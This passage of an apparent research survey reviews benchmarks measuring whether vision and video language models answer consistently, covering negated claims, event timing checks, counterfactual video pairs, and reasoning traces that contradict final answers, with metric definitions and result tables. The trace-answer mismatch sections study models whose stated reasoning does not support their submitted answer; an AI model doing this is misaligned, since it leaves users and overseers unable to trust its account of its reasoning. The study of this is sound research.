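The minimum picks out the rival option that the model is most likely to accept. Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.9, says yes to A with probability 0.8, and says yes to each other option with probability 0.1. Its score is 0.87. If the probability of saying yes to B alone rises to 0.7, the score falls to 0.66, because the model now tends to accept two options that can't both be correct.

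Gu and colleagues tested eleven open models on NegBench, which measures how well models handle negated descriptions of images. On its MSCOCO images, InternVL-3.0-8B had the highest multiple-choice accuracy, 93.2%. When the researchers inferred its choice from its answers to separate yes/no questions, its accuracy was only 54.1%. Its average consistency score was 0.56. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 81.7%, 51.5% and 0.52. Gu and colleagues conclude that consistency lags well behind accuracy. The drop between the two accuracies is better evidence for this than the consistency score, which isn't a percentage of questions. The score also falls when a model is merely unsure, and it is high when a model is confidently and coherently wrong.

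### A claim and its negation

A simpler measure is how often a model gives the same answer to a claim and its negation. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, adapted 20 visual tests from a set that psychologists use on people. Their benchmark, VisFactor, now includes results for models from 2026. Three of the tests ask whether two figures match, and the figures are abstract shapes, parts of maps, or cubes with marked faces. Each item has four versions:

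1. A matches B.
2. A differs from B.
3. B matches A.
4. B differs from A.

The model judges each version true or false. Versions 1 and 2 are negations of each other, and so are 3 and 4. The contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which the model gives both versions the same label. A coherent model scores 0%, random guessing gives about 50%, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 100%. The table shows the rates for some of the 39 models, in percent.

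| Model | Shapes | Maps | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 21.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 26.6 | 25.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.4 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| o3 | 40.6 | 18.8 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 89.6 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Huang and colleagues write that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate models on the whole benchmark, both have contradiction rates below 10%. GPT-5.5's rate is below 10% on every test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's is below 10% only on average, and it contradicted itself on a sixth of the cube pairs. The tests are small, with 64, 48 and 84 negation pairs, so the two models differ by only four pairs on maps.

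Gemini 2.5 Pro's contradiction rate averages about 87%, much worse than guessing, although the model did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 on ConVBench. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the same label to a claim and its negation every time. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a constant answer that ignores the image. A fault in how a model formats its answers could produce the same pattern, and the contradiction rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

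Reasoning before answering doesn't guarantee consistent answers. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, gave contradictory answers more often than GPT-4.1 on all three tests, most of all on shapes.

A low contradiction rate doesn't show that a model interprets the figures correctly. Qwen-VL-Max contradicted itself on 2.4% of cube pairs but got all four versions right for half of the cubes. A model that treated every pair of cubes as different would never contradict itself, and it would be right whenever the cubes did differ.

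The contradiction rate also misses contradictions that arise when A and B are swapped. Suppose a model accepts "A matches B" and rejects "A differs from B", then rejects "B matches A" and accepts "B differs from A". Both negation pairs have opposite answers, so the contradiction rate is zero, even though the answers to "A matches B" and "B matches A" conflict. VisFactor's accuracy score catches this because it requires all four answers to be correct.

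### Repeating the answer to a negated question

Negation can also apply to questions with many possible answers. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the color of the clean shirt?" and then, in a separate prompt, "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" If the shirt is blue, any other colour is a correct answer to the negated question. The model's answer has to change between the two prompts, so a model that ignores small changes in wording will fail.

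The evaluation included only cases in which the original answer was correct, so repeating it was always a mistake. A judge model checked whether the two answers meant the same thing, and its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three human annotators in 98% of the cases compared. The table shows the percentage of cases in which models repeated the original answer on two sets of visual questions, GQA and PTR.

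| Model | GQA | PTR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7 | 68.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.7 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6 | 42.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.3 | 31.4 |

Larger Gemma models repeated their answers less often, and the 27-billion-parameter model did better than both commercial models. When models changed their answers, they nearly always gave another answer of the right kind, such as a different colour.

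Some of these failures may occur because the questions are strange. People rarely ask what colour a shirt is not, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. "Never" is also ambiguous, because "What is never the color of the shirt?" can be about time. Yoon and colleagues used a language model to remove questions with unclear or misplaced negation. These made up about 17% of the original set, and most were removed because of "never".

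Across the six open models tested, with text and visual questions combined, a model was more likely to repeat its answer after a question was negated if it had been more confident in that answer. Confidence also goes with stable answers when a question is reworded, which is usually a good sign, but giving the same answer to a question and its negation is a contradiction.

Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause inside Gemma 3 12B. Attention heads are the components that control which earlier words a model draws on, and the researchers found some that help to retrieve the original answer. When the question is negated, these heads put less attention on the words that identify what it is about. In one such head, the share of attention on those words fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original. Other components promote an alternative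 answer of the same kind, often the same one whatever the original answer was. The model doesn't reliably use the fact that the shirt is blue to rule out blue, so it is especially likely to repeat "blue" if that is also the alternative these components promote.

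## Contradictory answers about the same video

Video adds questions about when things happen, and these give a model new ways to contradict itself. A model can answer that a person closes a laptop from 0 to 5 seconds, then answer "no" when asked whether the person closes it during that time. It can also keep answering "0 to 5 seconds" after someone edits the video so that the laptop closes at 20 seconds instead.

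### Locating an event and then checking it

Jung, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension*, tested for both failures. Their starting point is temporal grounding, in which a model gets a video and a description of an event and returns the event's start and end times. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the time that two intervals share divided by the time that they cover together:

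$$\text{IoU}(m, m') = \frac{|m \cap m'|}{|m \cup m'|}.$$

If an event lasts from 10 to 20 seconds and the model predicts 12 to 24, the intervals share 8 seconds and together cover 14, so the IoU is 0.57. An IoU of at least 0.5 counts as correct in the study.

The test set Charades-CON has 707 events from videos that last about 30 seconds, and ActivityNet-CON has 1,422 from videos of about two minutes. Jung and colleagues left out events that fill more than 70% of a video, since a model could locate those by naming the whole video. After the model locates an event, it faces four tests:

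- Reworded query: the model locates the event again from three rewordings of the description.
- Shifted clip: the researchers move the event's frames to another part of the video, and the model has to find them there. The new position overlaps the old one by only 20% on average.
- Whole-event verification: the model says whether the event happens in the interval that it gave. Some questions describe an altered event or ask whether the event is absent, so always saying yes doesn't work.
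- Verification of parts: for a girl raking leaves outside, the questions include "Is a young girl outside?" and "Is she inside the house?"

The relative consistency score is the model's score on only the events it located correctly the first time. The absolute score is the relative score multiplied by grounding accuracy, the share of events located correctly. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly located 34.6% of the Charades-CON events and had a relative score of 65.8% on whole-event verification, so its absolute score was 22.8%. The table gives grounding accuracy and the four relative scores on Charades-CON, in percent.

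| Model | Located | Reworded | Shifted | Whole event | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 65.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.5 | 74.3 | 32.8 | 62.4 | 71.3 |
| TimeChat | 30.5 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 45.9 | 51.2 |
| VTimeLLM | 27.3 | 83.2 | 26.9 | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| VTG-LLM | 26.0 | 62.1 | 32.0 | 23.1 | 38.4 |
| Video-ChatGPT | 14.4 | 89.2 | 8.8 | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| Video-LLaMA | 14.2 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 53.3 | 51.7 |

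These models are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Video-ChatGPT shows why the shifted clip is a useful test. It was the most consistent model when the query was reworded but the least consistent when the event moved, as one would expect from a model that makes little use of the footage. Video-LLaVA, another open model, gave intervals for the original and shifted videos with an average IoU of 0.8, although the event had moved. Jung and colleagues suspect that such models predict the timing from the wording of the query.

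Guessing scores about 50% on verification, and most of the open models did no better. TimeChat and VTimeLLM, which were designed to give timestamps, located about twice as many events as Video-LLaMA but were no better at confirming them. VTG-LLM scored far below chance, partly because it often answered yes/no questions with timestamps. Such answers count as inconsistent even though they aren't denials.

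The relative scores also cover different events for each model. Video-LLaMA located only about 100 of the 707 events, so its scores come from a small sample, perhaps of the easiest ones.

### Training on verification questions

Fine-tuning TimeChat to locate events, an obvious remedy, made it better at finding them but worse at confirming what it had found. Its grounding accuracy rose from 30.5% to 55.8%, while its relative score on whole-event verification fell from 45.9% to 30.0%.

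Jung and colleagues therefore developed VTune, which adds verification questions to the supervised training data. The model learns to confirm a reworded description when the interval is right, to reject a wrong description and say what is wrong with it, and to reject a wrong interval and give the right one. The table compares both kinds of training on Charades-CON, again with relative scores in percent.

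| Model and training | Located | Reworded | Shifted | Whole event | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeChat, original | 30.5 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 45.9 | 51.2 |
| TimeChat, locating only | 55.8 | 91.3 | 18.9 | 30.0 | 46.2 |
| TimeChat, VTune | 76.2 | 90.8 | 47.5 | 58.8 | 55.7 |
| Video-LLaMA, original | 14.2 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
| Video-LLaMA, locating only | 45.1 | 71.8 | 19.7 | 54.9 | 51.8 |
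| Video-LLaMA, VTune | 54.4 | 70.3 | 20.0 | 56.5 | 55.2 |

VTune helped TimeChat. The questions with wrong intervals seem to account for most of the gain on shifted clips, since the score was only 20.4% without them.

The evidence that training made Video-LLaMA more consistent is much weaker. Its absolute score on whole-event verification rose from 7.5% to 30.7%, but its relative score rose by only about three points, so nearly all of the absolute gain came from locating more events. Even TimeChat's 58.8% isn't far above guessing. The training questions also closely resemble the test questions, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format.

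In *Understanding Temporal Logic Consistency in Video-Language Models through Cross-Modal Attention Discriminability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked inside TimeChat for a cause of its contradictory answers. They identified the attention heads that draw most on the video and measured what share of those heads' attention to the video went to frames within the event's true interval. This share had a correlation of 0.48 with their consistency score. However, the score multiplies the accuracy of two localisations, so the correlation may largely reflect accuracy.

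They then used the VTune data to train the heads to distinguish more sharply between moments. Grounding accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%, and the absolute score on whole-event verification rose from 44.8% to 52.9%. The relative score, which is the absolute score divided by grounding accuracy, rose from about 59% to about 64%. On shifted clips, the relative score stayed at about 47%.

Larger models have some ability to check their own localisations. In *RVG-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro generated ten candidate intervals for each query and selected the one it rated most reliable. This raised its average IoU from 44.4% with a single attempt to 50.0%. The open models in the study didn't reliably benefit.

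Models can also give contradictory answers when the same event is filmed from a different camera. *EgoExo-Con* (Jung, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of videos that show one event from a head-mounted camera and from an outside camera. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 70% of yes/no questions correctly from either view, but only 52.3% correctly from both. If its errors in the two views had been unrelated, it would have answered 49% correctly from both. People scored 91–92% on each view and 89.4% on both.

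### Two videos and two questions

*CCTVBench* (April 2026) tests whether answers change when the outcome of a traffic scene changes. Zhou, Guo and colleagues started with 305 real accident videos and used a video generator to continue the opening of each scene without a crash. GPT-5 wrote pairs of mutually exclusive questions about each scene, and people checked them.

Each quadruple consists of the two videos and two questions. In one of the published scenes, a black car and the car with the camera collide side-on at an intersection. One question is about a side-on collision and the other is about a rear-end collision. The table gives the correct answers and a letter for each.

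| Question | Crash video | No-crash video |
|---|---|---|
| Side-on collision? | *a*: yes | *c*: no |
| Rear-end collision? | *b*: no | *d*: no |

Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let $P$ be the share of the 1,776 quadruples in which the model gives the answers in brackets. The strictest score, QuadAcc, requires all four answers to be correct:

$$\text{QuadAcc} = P(a=1,\ b=0,\ c=0,\ d=0).$$

Video consistency compares the answers to one question across the two videos, and question consistency compares the answers to both questions about one video:

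$$\text{Video consistency} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(a=1,\ c=0) + P(b=0,\ d=0)\big]$$

$$\text{Question consistency} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(a=1,\ b=0) + P(c=0,\ d=0)\big]$$

Suppose a model answers yes to the side-on collision question for both videos and no to the rear-end question for both. Three of the four answers are right. Its video consistency is 0.5, because it fails on the side-on question, where its answer should have changed between videos, and passes on the rear-end question, where no is correct for both. Its question consistency is also 0.5, because it passes on the crash video and fails on the no-crash video, and its QuadAcc is 0.

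Zhou and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes and its accuracy on those whose correct answer is no. A model that behaved this way in every scene would have a balanced accuracy of 83% without ever detecting whether there had been a crash. The table gives results for some of the models, in percent. The last two rows are calculated from the definitions.

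| Model | Balanced accuracy | Video consistency | Question consistency | QuadAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 70.4 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.7 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 57.5 | 52.6 | 47.3 | 12.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 10.7 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58.5 | 28.4 | 29.1 | 6.6 |
| Always "no" | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
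| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

GPT-5 mini has the highest QuadAcc, but its score is still about 45 points below its balanced accuracy. The two consistency scores are harder to interpret because a model that always answers "no" gets 50% on both. Qwen3-VL-8B scores only two points higher.

These averages combine very different results. GPT-5 mini rejected the false alternative in both videos 87% of the time, but it correctly changed its answer from yes to no on the other question only 29% of the time. When it did make that change, it usually got the whole quadruple right.

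Some of the difference between commercial and open models may come from the set-up. The open models received one question at a time and answered with a single word, while the commercial models received the questions about each video in a batch to save money. Receiving two incompatible questions together could make it easier for a model to avoid answering yes to both. Questions about causes are awkward for the no-crash video, since asking what caused a crash assumes there was one. These questions and the counterfactual ones had the lowest QuadAcc.

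Artefacts in the generated videos probably don't reveal the answers, because a simple classifier could tell generated videos from real ones only 53.6% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also used the paired video to improve the answers without training the model. Their method computes the model's scores for the possible next words with each video, then exaggerates the difference:

$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{paired}}.$$

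This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's QuadAcc from 10.7% to 18.6%. But outside the benchmark, people rarely have a second video of the same scene with a different outcome.

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to test larger models on 600 pairs of mostly short videos. The two videos in a pair show the same things but differ in timing or motion. For example, a girl walking in a park speeds up in one and slows down in the other. Each question has opposite answers for the two videos, so a model that gives the same answer for both must be wrong about one of them.

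| | Single answers correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% | 13.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered a question correctly for both videos 60.2% of the time. This result and its accuracy on single answers imply that it was right for exactly one video on 32% of questions, which means it gave the same answer to both. GPT-5 did this on about 38% of questions. Additional reasoning before answering raised GPT-5's score on all four answers by only 3.3 points.

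A model can also give wrong answers about the order of events when its internal activity contains the right information. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) describes a model that rejected both competing claims about a video, even though a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity ranked them correctly.

### The facts behind a correct answer

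*Tracking the Truth* (Cao, Le and colleagues, 2026) keeps the video unchanged and tests whether a model knows the facts that its answer depends on. Its benchmark, STEMO-Bench, appeared in May 2026 and has 977 target questions about 88 videos. One target question is whether player 66, in a red shirt, passes the ball to player 27 before a goal. Its three supporting questions are whether player 66 wears a red shirt, whether 66 passes to 27, and whether 27 scores.

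Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of target questions that the model answers correctly. If question $i$ has $m_i$ supporting questions and the model gets $k_i$ of them right, then

$$A_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{k_i}{m_i}.$$

A model that correctly answers yes to the question about the players but denies that player 66 passes to player 27 scores 2/3 for the question about the players. Target questions that the model answers wrongly don't count. The table gives results in percent.

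| Model | Target questions | All supporting questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.4 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.3 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 | 32.5 | 43.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.4 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 54.7 | 74.7 | 83.7 |
| Video-R1-7B | 24.8 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| VideoRFT-7B | 38.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 |

GPT-5 answered about half as many target questions correctly as Gemini 3.1 Pro but has a slightly higher consistency score. GPT-5 did much better on supporting questions when it had the target right than on supporting questions overall, which suggests that it often relied on the facts they test. VideoRFT-7B did slightly worse on them when it had the target right, so its correct target answers are little evidence that it followed the events. Video-R1-7B's 19.6% is below what guessing would give on yes/no questions like the published examples,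 and may partly reflect answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

Because the score gives partial credit, it doesn't show how many correct answers had full support. *From Plausible to Grounded* (Quan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that do, but for only 200 samples. It tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B could correctly describe a relation in a video, then an attribute involved in that relation, and then say whether the object existed. The model got 36.6% of the relations right. When it got the relation right, it got the attribute right 59.7% of the time, and when it got both right, it got the object right 78.3% of the time. Multiplying the last two figures shows that the model got both the attribute and the object right for only 47% of its correct relations.

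### What the three designs detect

Jung and colleagues' verification questions are the most direct test for contradictions about timing, because each question uses the interval the model has just given. CCTVBench can't detect these contradictions because its questions don't depend on an earlier answer. It is good at detecting answers that stay the same when the outcome changes, much as the shifted-clip test does for event times.

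STEMO-Bench can detect a correct answer that the model reached without knowing the underlying facts, but it is easier than CCTVBench to pass by always answering yes. All the answers in the example about the players are yes, so such a model would get full marks on it, but would fail every CCTVBench quadruple.

None of the three designs gives credit for consistent but wrong answers. A model that places an event at the wrong time and then confirms its mistake is consistent, but Jung and colleagues exclude this case. STEMO-Bench likewise ignores wrong target answers, and CCTVBench counts any wrong answer as a failed quadruple. All three score only the submitted answers, so they can't detect a reasoning trace that contradicts the model's answer.

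## Reasoning that contradicts the final answer

Checking a reasoning trace against its own answer requires only one response and no knowledge of the correct answer. Cao and colleagues give an example from MathVision in which the model must locate a kangaroo in a drawing of overlapping shapes. The trace concludes that the kangaroo is in the square and the triangle but not in the circle. The model then submits option B, the correct answer, which places the kangaroo in the circle and the square but not in the triangle.

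Trace-answer inconsistency like this can take four forms:

- Sound reasoning, wrong answer: the trace reaches the correct answer, but the model submits something else.
- Faulty reasoning, right answer: the trace reaches a wrong answer, but the model submits the correct one, as with the kangaroo.
- Two different wrong answers: the trace and the submitted answer disagree, and neither is correct. This can't happen when there are only two options.
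- No conclusion: the trace breaks off, or discusses the options without choosing one.

"Sound" and "faulty" here describe only the answer a trace reaches, so a sound trace can contain two mistakes that cancel out. The usual checks also ignore mistakes inside the trace. Under the judge prompt in *SAIL-RL* (2025), a method for teaching models when and how to think, a trace that claims 1+1=3 and is followed by the answer 3 counts as consistent, because the answer matches the reasoning. Kancheti and colleagues apply the same rule, so a low inconsistency rate doesn't show that a model reasons correctly.

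### When the trace and the answer disagree

It isn't clear whether a model's reasoning or its answer is more often right when the two disagree. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed the responses of Video-R1-7B, Feng and colleagues' video model, on MMVU in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They found sound reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4% of responses and faulty reasoning with a right answer in 2.5%.

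Maaz and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and got a similar total but a very different split. The trace and the answer disagreed in 18.2% of all responses and in 15% of those with correct answers. The model answered 64% of questions correctly, so about 9.6% of all responses had a right answer and a conflicting trace. That leaves at most 8.6% with sound reasoning and a wrong answer.

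The two studies' set-ups differ, but Huang and colleagues may also have counted plausible reasoning as correct. They report an accuracy of 62.9% for the model. If their split is right, the reasoning was correct in about 79% of responses, and submitting the trace's conclusion would have raised accuracy by 16 points. Cao and colleagues found the opposite on image tasks, where the submitted answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion.

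A mismatch can even be an improvement, since the final answer can be correct when the reasoning contains an error. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false sentence about the image at the start of the trace and let the model continue. They tested ten open reasoning models on questions about photographs that each model could answer correctly without interference. With a neutral sentence in the same place, the models answered 94% of the questions correctly. With the false sentence, they gave the answer it implied 46% of the time and the correct answer 50% of the time.

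A model that keeps a false claim throughout its trace counts as consistent if it follows the claim to a wrong answer, but as inconsistent if it corrects the error by answering correctly from the image.

### How a judge compares them

A simple program can usually read an option letter from the answer tags. Finding the conclusion in a few hundred words of reasoning is harder, so researchers use a judge model. Jia and colleagues divide its task into four steps, and Cao and colleagues use nearly the same ones:

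1. Extract the conclusion that the trace reaches.
2. Extract the submitted answer and put it in a standard form.
3. Compare the two.
4. Abstain if there is nothing to compare.

In the first step, the judge has to identify the model's conclusion, even if it is wrong. Cao and colleagues therefore withhold the correct answer from the judge when they evaluate finished models. If a trace contains several successive answers, the judge also needs a rule for choosing between them. Maaz and colleagues instruct it to use the last explicit conclusion. Jia and colleagues found that their judge sometimes chose an early, provisional answer and missed a brief later correction.

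Standardising the answer mostly means replacing an option letter with the text of that option. Otherwise, a trace that ends in "trailer" would seem to disagree with the answer "B" even when option B is "trailer". Jia and colleagues also ignore missing units and differences in number format. But in their instructions for PuzzleVQA, Cao and colleagues treat "orange" and "light orange" as different answers, because the puzzles can offer both.

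This step fails when the answer options are pictures. The trace may describe the right picture and the model may submit that picture's letter, but a judge that reads only text can't match the letter to the picture. Jia and colleagues found that their judge could wrongly flag such responses as inconsistent.

The procedures differ most when the trace has no usable conclusion. In another of Cao and colleagues' examples, the task is to pick which of five buildings made of cubes *cannot* be made from a given building by moving one cube. The trace ends with the conclusion that none of the five can be made, and the model submits A, but the correct answer is C.

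Cao and colleagues' prompt for evaluation benchmarks requires the trace to commit to one of the listed options, so the judge should record "None". Their prompts for training data instead call for copying any explicit conclusion, so the response would count as a contradiction. Strictly, it isn't one, because if none of the buildings can be made, A can't be made either. Maaz and colleagues' prompt requires the judge to name a letter for the trace and doesn't let it abstain, so the response would pass if the judge happened to pick A.

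Other researchers ask for a single verdict on the whole response. Kancheti and colleagues tell the judge to mark a vague trace as "uncertain", but allow only "YES" or "NO" as output. The judge in *Escape the Language Prior* (2026), a study of audio reasoning, counts any visibly cut-off trace as inconsistent. *SAIL-RL* is stricter in another way, since an answer also fails if it introduces numbers or objects that the trace doesn't mention.

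A sizable share of responses can lack a conclusion or final answer. In *From Perception to Integration* (2026), 16.6% of responses on one task reached the length limit before the model gave a final answer.

### The formulas and a worked example

Let $N$ be the number of responses, $K$ the number with correct answers, $I$ the number judged inconsistent, and $I_K$ the number that are both correct and inconsistent. The main measures are then

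$$\text{Inconsistency rate} = \frac{I}{N}, \qquad \text{CACR} = \frac{N - I}{N}, \qquad \text{TAC} = \frac{K - I_K}{K},$$

$$\text{Correct-but-inconsistent rate} = \frac{I_K}{N}, \qquad \text{RC-Acc} = \frac{K}{N} - \frac{I_K}{N}.$$

Kancheti and colleagues report the inconsistency rate. Cao and colleagues do too, but they include only valid responses in $N$. Huang and colleagues report the "CoT and Answer Consistency Rate" (CACR), the share of responses that the judge labels consistent. CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for the trace. Maaz and colleagues report "Think–Answer Consistency" (TAC), which is the same share among correct answers only. Jia and colleagues report the correct-but-inconsistent rate and reliability-conditioned accuracy (RC-Acc), which is ordinary accuracy minus that rate.

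Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, and a judge sorts them as follows.

| | Trace agrees | Trace contradicts | No conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 520 | 60 | 20 | 600 |
| Wrong answer | 280 | 90 | 30 | 400 |
| Total | 800 | 150 | 50 | 1,000 |

The results depend on how the researchers treat the 50 traces without a conclusion. In the first column below, these traces don't count as inconsistent, and the first three measures also leave them out of the denominator. The last two measures always divide by all 1,000 responses.

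| Measure | No conclusion set aside | No conclusion counted as inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| CACR | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| TAC | 89.7% | 86.7% |
| Correct-but-inconsistent rate | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| RC-Acc | 54.0% | 52.0% |

The same responses can therefore give an inconsistency rate of 15.8% or 20%. The TAC of 86.7% means 13.3% of correct answers lack a trace that supports them. The correct-but-inconsistent rate can be as low as 6%.

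It isn't always clear which column applies to a published figure. Cao and colleagues count "None" as inconsistent, but they restrict the rate to responses whose trace and answer "can be extracted and evaluated". Both rules can hold if extraction only requires some text between the tags, and the rate would then be 20%. Jia and colleagues let the judge abstain when the model gives no valid answer, and abstentions don't add to the inconsistency rate. If the judge also abstains when the trace has no conclusion, RC-Acc is 54%. But they describe inconsistency as including traces that don't justify the answer, and if that covers traces with no conclusion, RC-Acc is 52%.

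The handling of responses that lack a usable trace or answer may explain a large discrepancy in Cao and colleagues' results. After outcome-only reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an inconsistency rate of 15.8% on MathVision in their main results, but 60.7% in their breakdown of responses by correctness and consistency. The two figures would fit together if the breakdown counted those responses as inconsistent and the main results left them out.

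About 53% of all responses would have to be unusable. That is a large share, but many responses may well have failed to produce an answer, since the model's accuracy was only 13%, half of what Jia and colleagues measured for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a sample of the same benchmark. On PuzzleVQA, where accuracy was much higher, the two figures are nearly the same.

### What the choice of denominator hides

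Maaz and colleagues count only correct answers because a model that is consistently wrong could otherwise get a high score. As a result, TAC can't detect sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. In the example, the content of the 400 wrong responses doesn't affect TAC.

Correct answers aren't always more consistent than wrong ones. On VSI-Bench, Maaz and colleagues found that Video-R1's reasoning trace conflicted with 48.3% of its correct answers, but with 20.6% of its answers overall. This can happen when most of the traces are wrong. An answer that follows a wrong trace is wrong but counts as consistent, so a large share of the correct answers come from cases where the model departed from its trace.

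If two studies treat missing conclusions in the same way, their measures are easy to convert:

$$\text{RC-Acc} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{TAC}.$$

In the example, 60% times 86.7% is 52%. Under this formula, a model can improve its RC-Acc while becoming less consistent. Suppose another model gets 700 answers right, 140 of them with conflicting traces. Its RC-Acc is 56%, higher than either figure in the table, although a fifth of its correct answers contradict their reasoning.

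Cao and colleagues also report accuracy among consistent responses only. In the example, 520 of the 800 consistent responses (65%) are correct, compared with 40% of the other 200, so consistency would be a useful sign that an answer is right. Their Qwen2.5-VL-7B model showed this pattern on MathVista after outcome-only training, with 74.8% of consistent responses correct, compared with 67.9% of all responses. On PuzzleVQA, its consistent responses were slightly less accurate than the rest.

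### Shuffling the options but keeping the trace

Huang and colleagues have a second test, which needs no judge. The model answers a multiple-choice question in the usual way. The researchers then reorder the options, give the model the same image or video together with the trace it has already written, and have it generate only a new answer. If $x$ is the image or video, $q$ the question with its options, $t$ the trace and $\mathcal{S}$ the reordering, the option-shuffling consistency rate is

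$$\text{OSCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i, q_i, t_i) = f(x_i, \mathcal{S}(q_i), t_i)\big].$$

The two answers must have the same content, so if "a cup" moves from C to B, a consistent model should change its answer from C to B. The table gives the rate for a model after supervised fine-tuning, after further training with GRPO, and after ACRE. ACRE, Huang and colleagues' version of GRPO, rewards the model for giving the same correct answer after a shuffle.

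| Model | TempCompass | MMVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 31.4% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 10.4% | 49.8% | 25.6% |
| ACRE | 17.3% | 74.6% | 29.6% |

Some of these rates are very low. Choosing at random among four options would reproduce the original answer 25% of the time, so a rate of 5.9% can't come from confusion alone, and something must be leading the model away from its original answer.

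Huang and colleagues' explanation is that traces learned from supervised examples often end with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". Suppose a trace correctly observes that a man picks up a cup and ends by naming option C, the cup. After the shuffle, the cup is option B and a book is option C. The trace still names C, but its reasoning now supports B. If the model chooses C, the test records a failure, even though the reasoning was sound and agreed with the answer until the researchers changed what C meant.

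Suppose the model follows the letter in a share $p$ of cases and otherwise keeps its original choice. If the shuffle always moves that choice to a new letter, the rate is $1 - p$. If all orders of four options are equally likely, the choice keeps its letter a quarter of the time, so the rate is $1 - 0.75p$, which can't fall below 25%. Rates of 5.9% and 12.5% therefore suggest either that the shuffle usually moved the chosen option and the model nearly always followed the letter, or that many of the second answers were unreadable.

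The option-shuffling test measures a different property from CACR, since the two did not rise together on MMVU. CACR was 82.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 82.8% after ACRE, while the option-shuffling rate rose from 31.4% to 74.6%. ACRE barely changed the link between trace and answer in ordinary responses, but it did change how the model handled a trace whose letters no longer matched the options.

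A high rate is also hard to interpret, because the model can still see the video. It could ignore the trace, answer from the video both times, and get a perfect score. A model that copies the letter from its trace would get a much lower score, even though it relies on the trace more.

Models can also change their answers because the options are in a different order. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), which used 20-option questions, reordering all the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers, and reordering only those the model had effectively ruled out changed 15.3%. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same content on only 39.3% of medical questions after the options were shuffled. Some failures on Huang and colleagues' test may therefore be unrelated to the trace.

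*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserts a step partway through the reasoning stating that the options have new letters, then checks whether the model adopts them or returns to the original ones. A simpler fix for Huang and colleagues' test would be to delete the option letters from each trace before the shuffle, so that the trace could guide the second answer only through its content. Running the test again without a trace would show how often the answers match because of the video alone.

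## What makes inconsistency rates comparable across benchmarks

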